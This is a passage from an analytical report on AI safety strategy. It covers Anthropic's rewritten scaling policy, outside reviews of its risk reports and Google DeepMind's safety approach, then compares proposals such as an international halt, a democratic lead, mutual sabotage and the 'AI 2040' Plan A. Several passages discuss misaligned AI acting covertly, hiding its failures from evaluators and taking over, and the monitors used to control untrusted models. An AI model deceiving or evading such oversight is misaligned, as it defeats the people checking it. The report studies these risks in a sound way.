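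In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained why it was rewriting the policy. The first two hopes had largely come true. The company had developed filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were blurry. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to put the highest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judges that protecting models from the most capable states is "currently not possible". Bowman's second chapter had required about that level of security.

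The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations describe how to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low" while AI advances rapidly, which is the closest the policy comes to a victory condition. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally enforce these recommendations on every leading developer, with countries harmonising their rules. It plans to encourage this by example, research and lobbying, but says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

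Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress by contributing to research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. In the likelier situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless, Anthropic doesn't commit to a delay but says it would strongly consider one.

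In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky gives a more personal defence of the rewrite, which he led. He had felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite finding could have forced a damaging pause with little public benefit. He also thinks people work hardest towards goals that are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner in a 5K goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. Anthropic therefore now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and grades its own progress. By April 2026, it had launched the experimental security projects on its first list of goals and replaced that goal with more detailed ones (Anthropic, 2026).

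Karnofsky's argument about pressure is good, but the new policy doesn't remove all of that pressure. Anthropic can still be obliged to delay if it is ahead and finds that a model is highly capable. His argument about goals is sound management, but it changes the document's purpose. Anthropic used to derive its goals from what would make the risk low and now derives them from what it can achieve. In this report's terms, the company's own commitments have become a playbook, and the part that resembles a plan has become advice to everyone.

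The rewrite also made some people trust Anthropic less. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The LessWrong copy of that post includes Yudkowsky's reaction that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

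Williams and Freund, who write for the governance institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023 and that Anthropic broadened it in the second version. People therefore had some reason to read the original as close to binding. The two researchers were rather negative about v3.0 at first but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

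In *The Checklist*, Bowman had proposed a test for such policies, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher sceptical of these dangers. A policy passes if another company could adopt it, put someone in charge who thought the risks were mostly nonsense, and still behave safely or at least fail in public. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good roadmap or risk report. He relies on outsiders to compare the documents and embarrass companies whose work is poor. So the new policy fails the first half of Bowman's test, and whether a company would at least fail in public depends on how much outsiders can see.

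### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August report, *Risk Report* (2026), argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the company claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so most of the reassurance comes from the first two claims.

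METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

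This favourable verdict is temporary, because the argument for it gets weaker as the models get better. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On the same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

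METR had much better access for the November work, but readers can't check most of it. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a reasonable safety concern, but removing the evidence weakens a system that now relies on public embarrassment instead of the promise to pause.

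### Google DeepMind's half of the picture

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sorts the dangers of AI into four areas. Misuse is when a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment is when an AI knowingly does something its developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms the AI doesn't foresee. Structural risks arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault.

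Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" addresses only misuse and misalignment. It argues that ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply.

The approach rests on four stated assumptions: AI won't stop at human ability, very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, AI could then speed up its own development, and progress will stay roughly continuous. Continuous progress means that steady increases in computing power and research effort won't produce sudden large jumps in ability. This last assumption matters most because it lets the company test its methods on each generation of models before relying on them for the next. But continuous progress could still be fast. If AI research accelerates sharply, several generations could go by in the time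 people need to study one.

Google DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model to have the right goals. People can't easily judge work that is beyond them, so two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a person decides which copy is right. The second is to assume that this training has failed and treat the model like an untrusted employee. Developers restrict what it can access and have other AI systems watch it and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors.

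To show that a model is safe, the company would write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The simplest argument is that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop working, and METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic was still relying on it in 2026. The strongest argument would come from understanding a model well enough to certify it without testing every input, but Shah and colleagues say the field is far from that level of understanding. They describe how red teams could attack the assumptions behind a safety case but don't commit the company to stop if it can't make such a case.

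Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't end-to-end. They call it a research agenda and "only half of the picture", and they consider governance at least as important as the technical half. They leave new risks from superintelligence for later work. They also disagree with OpenAI's original plan, since they see automated alignment research as a way to go faster and not as the main goal.

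### What outsiders ask for and what the law requires

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts awards the grades, based on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. One category, existential safety, covers whether a company has a credible strategy for keeping very powerful AI under control. No company scored above a D in that category in either the July or the December 2025 edition, although Anthropic's overall grade was a C+. Google DeepMind objected that the July edition didn't capture all of its safety work. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence in this category, because outsiders can't find the mistakes in a strategy they haven't seen.

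Governments have begun to require frameworks. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give regulators a framework, but they need to publish only a summary, and only when publishing it helps to reduce risk.

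Neither requires a company to describe a victory condition or explain how the world would reach it if competitors behaved badly. That may not change soon, because no leading company has published an end-to-end plan, and Karnofsky has observed that in the current political climate governments find it much easier to require what AI companies already do.

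## Rival victory conditions and whether the field could share one

Some campaigners and researchers, and one chief executive, have gone further than the companies' safety frameworks and described how the whole world might handle advanced AI safely. They disagree about the goal. Some want nobody to build superintelligence for decades, while others want democracies to build it first.

### Preventing superintelligence

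In the early 2020s, Yudkowsky argued that dealing with the deployment problem would require a pivotal act. His deliberately blunt example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He also thought that any AI weak enough to be harmless would be too weak to stop a careless rival.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thought even planning such an act did harm. Rivals who learned that a company meant to destroy their chips would rush to finish first. The company would also have to hire people willing to break laws for the greater good, and its managers could never be sure those people wouldn't turn on them. Critch preferred a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each bring about part of the change. In his example, they harden the internet and install devices that disable any hardware running rogue AI.

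Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers. He suspected that Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vaguer. Critch is probably right that announcing a pivotal act would frighten rivals. If governments shared the work, a company wouldn't be the one using force, but force would still be needed against governments that refused.

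Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, now wants the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. In an update on its mission and strategy, MIRI (2024) said it expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent extinction, but that the public debate after ChatGPT had made government action more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the halt to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. A commenter on the update objected that serious enhancement is probably many decades away, in which case the halt would have to last at least as long.

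*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later proposal by MIRI researchers, describes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train an AI, track AI chips and monitor their use. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using today's AI.

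The campaign group ControlAI published a timetable in *A Narrow Path* (2024). In the first phase, countries pass laws that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they set up international institutions so that the ban survives their rivalries. They wait until the third to develop the science they would need to build transformative AI that stays under human control. *The Compendium*, which Connor Leahy and others published the same year, is more of a call to action, arguing that the race to build superintelligence is leading toward human extinction and asking ordinary citizens to help stop it.

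All of this depends on governments keeping a ban in place for decades. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last big nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. Cheating would also get easier, because better chips and algorithms let people train the same AI with less hardware. To address this, MIRI's researchers propose banning dangerous research, but governments would then have to police what scientists study.

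### Keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence before China. He expected the US government to take charge of the effort by 2027 or 2028. He also thought a lead would make AI safer, since a developer two years ahead would have far more time to work on alignment than one two months ahead.

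Amodei described a similar "entente" strategy in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. It would then share the benefits with countries that supported it, until the holdouts found it better to join.

Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), still supports the coalition and calls blocking China's access to chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single action. But he also worries that the winners might abuse their power. He wants democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he counts AI companies among the groups that might seize power. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because even dictators don't want terrorists to have them.

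A lead makes the world safer only if it is long enough to align the AI and the leader uses the time to do so. It may also provoke rivals. Anthropic has argued for export controls on the grounds that the first nation with powerful AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a government that believes this about its rival has a strong reason to race, steal or sabotage. Amodei answers that AI could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow, so letting an autocracy develop powerful AI first is too great a risk.

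This is a good argument against helping China catch up, but a weaker one against slowing both countries down. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing much of its lead. Amodei has since called for a slowdown himself.

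### Deterrence and defence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state that comes close to dominating the world through AI. The sabotage might escalate from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the threat would deter states from trying. The end state is a standoff that gives states more time but no permanent settlement.

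Critics doubt that states could tell when a rival had gone too far. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of a similar arrangement, explains that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch and each side knows the other can see it. With AI, governments would have to rely on experts who disagree, and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A state that feared sabotage would also have a reason to hide its computers, which would give its rivals a reason to strike early.

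Supporters can reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide, and that states could agree in advance on what would provoke an attack. But if states can agree on that and check for it, they already have much of what they would need for a treaty.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejects end states in which a single actor controls everyone else's technology. Since 2023 he has promoted "d/acc", a decentralised version of the defensive acceleration that Convergence Analysis considered. His priorities include provably secure software, hardware that anyone can inspect and protection against pandemics.

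In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Buterin's more recent thinking. Buterin doesn't know whether AI will remain a normal technology or whether superintelligence will arrive by about 2030, and he likes d/acc because it is clearly worth doing in both cases. If he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by then, he would be closer to supporting an international slowdown.

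The strongest objection to d/acc is that defence may not keep up. Amodei is fairly hopeful about cybersecurity but not about biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while defenders have to detect it and organise vaccinations for huge numbers of people. Mowshowitz thinks d/acc is good but won't be enough if superintelligence arrives. D/acc works best as a playbook, and Buterin seems to want something more for the worst case. He suggests that people who fear AI and people who don't should agree now on a set of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a pause. Each side could accept this because each expects events to prove it right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would keep it, since people have ignored so many earlier red lines.

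### Plans for different amounts of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes what to aim for at each level of political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives people about ten years to invest in safety and develop AI slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company spends its two-to-nine-month lead on making AI safe enough to take over the work. In Plan D, there is almost no lead time, and a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. There is also a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort and the priority is to create more political will.

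Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He nevertheless recommends focusing on Plans C and D, which gives people inside AI companies an especially important role.

This advice depends on how easily anyone can change the amount of political will. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance of ending up with Plan C or D. Cutting the risk in those cases by one percentage point would lower the overall risk by 0.6 points, while moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower it by 0.68 points. These reductions are about equal, so someone better at persuading politicians than at improving safety techniques shouldn't necessarily follow Greenblatt's advice.

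### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for the most cooperative case. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed this up as slowing everything down, though the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

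The plan begins with a deal around 2029. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records show where the rest went. It also calculates that a secret project running on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

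Developers would have to publish their research, so that outsiders could check it and other companies and countries could catch up. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the data centres they had built under it, so that a new race would not be faster than the old one.

The two countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Systems at that level do most of the alignment research while people keep them in secure data centres and have other AIs watch them. Once everyone is confident that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons but keep making ordinary policy themselves.

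If alignment takes longer, the pause can continue indefinitely, which is a real fallback but not a very secure one. The AI Futures Project rejects an immediate shutdown, which it calls Plan S, partly because it expects such an agreement to be unstable. A pause that went on for decades would face some of the same dangers, and AI would be much more capable by then.

Astral Codex Ten presents Plan A as a minimum standard, so any other proposal should lead to an outcome at least as good. This is a reasonable demand, but the chance that a proposal will be adopted matters too. The group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry a risk of total catastrophe of about 15%. The chance that the world both adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is therefore between about 4% and 17%. A weaker measure that governments are much more likely to adopt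 could easily do more good.

Many critics don't believe that superintelligence is coming soon. If they are right, Plan A would be a very expensive mistake, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. Others accept that it is coming soon but still object to the plan. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. If China thinks an American training method is unsafe, the two governments can argue, threaten each other or shut down each other's computers. Few leaders would accept terms that put their economy at a rival's mercy. One of the scenario's creators replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and that better procedures are welcome. The comparison is fair, but the lack of a dispute procedure would still make the deal hard to sign.

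Another objection in the critique is that China may not see a need for the deal. The United States leads in AI by perhaps eight months, but China leads in many other industries and may not believe that it is about to lose. The reply was that if China does catch up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but the two countries may never want one at the same time. Mowshowitz considers the possibility that China would accept only equality and the United States only superiority, which would make a deal impossible. He still doesn't give up on a deal, because governments have often signed agreements that looked impossible shortly before.

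The argument about surveillance is partly about two separate issues, tracking chips and banning new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* deals mostly with chips. It persuasively compares the rules for tracking them to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. It also acknowledges that banning new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom.

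The critics' more serious worry is that governments could read what people ask AI to do. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* says that under the plan, only computing power equal to 100,000 H100s (a leading AI chip) comes with a guarantee that nobody stores users' conversations. The plan allows up to a million times as much without that guarantee. In a world where nearly all work goes through AI, being able to read those conversations would give governments extraordinary power, whatever the rules for chip factories. The scenario's creator replied that the plan would still work with much more private use. If so, the plan should probably allow more of it.

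MIRI objects that the alignment work itself would fail. Soares calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people working with AI to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks its best chance is to produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development. The two camps are closer than these objections suggest, since someone from the AI Futures Project said in an online discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

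### What the plans share and where they conflict

| Proposal | End state | Who must act | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | No superintelligence until people understand it far better | The US and China, then other governments | A ban can last for decades |
| Democratic lead | Democracies have the strongest AI and contain autocracies | The US, its allies and AI companies | The lead is long enough, and the leader spends it on safety |
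| Mutual sabotage | No state dares to try for dominance | Rival great powers | States can recognise an attempt in time |
| d/acc | Nobody dominates because defence is strong | Inventors, companies and funders | Defence can keep up with far more capable AI |
| Plan A | Aligned superintelligence around 2040, with power widely spread | The US and China | The deal lasts until people solve alignment |

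Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If it takes a few months, a modest lead could provide enough time. Kokotajlo thinks a few months probably aren't enough, and that even a decade would probably be too short for humans working without AI. If humans have to become smarter first, only a long halt would provide enough time.

People with these different expectations could agree on a conditional plan, in which developers use a lead to pause and governments turn the pause into a halt if the evidence gets worse. But they would have to agree in advance on what evidence would count, and Kokotajlo warns that a capable, misaligned AI might hide its failures until it is too late. The plan would also need a rule for cases where there is no clear evidence either way.

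Even good evidence about alignment wouldn't settle who should hold power. Plan A gives China a large share of control, while Amodei wants democracies to outmatch China. Ramez Naam, a critic whom Mowshowitz answers, thinks Plan A's restrictions would probably lead to authoritarianism. Nearly everyone in the debate could accept a victory condition with no AI takeover, no great-power war over AI and no small group seizing power. That condition would rule out some terrible outcomes, but it wouldn't determine whether to race or stop.

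*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine visions to look for policies that help under many of them. The paper, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, finds that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all nine. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power.

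Racing and halting conflict most directly. A country that wants to stay ahead builds more data centres and trains larger models, which leaves more computing power for anyone who later breaks an agreement. It also keeps its research secret, while Plan A requires developers to publish theirs. The shared goal of better security therefore needs a narrower definition. Most plans benefit if thieves can't steal a finished model, but they differ on whether rivals should know how to train one. Even the narrower goal fits poorly with mutual sabotage, because the threat weakens as data centres become harder to attack.

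An international halt and Plan A both depend on verification, which would also make deterrence less dangerous by showing states what their rivals are doing. A country that wants to lead and then negotiate from strength, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would need it for the negotiation. Someone who expects no deal has less reason to fund it, but the early costs are small compared with what companies spend on data centres. Astral Codex Ten says the technology would take one to two years to get ready, so governments that want to be able to sign a deal at the start of 2029 need to begin serious work by 2027.
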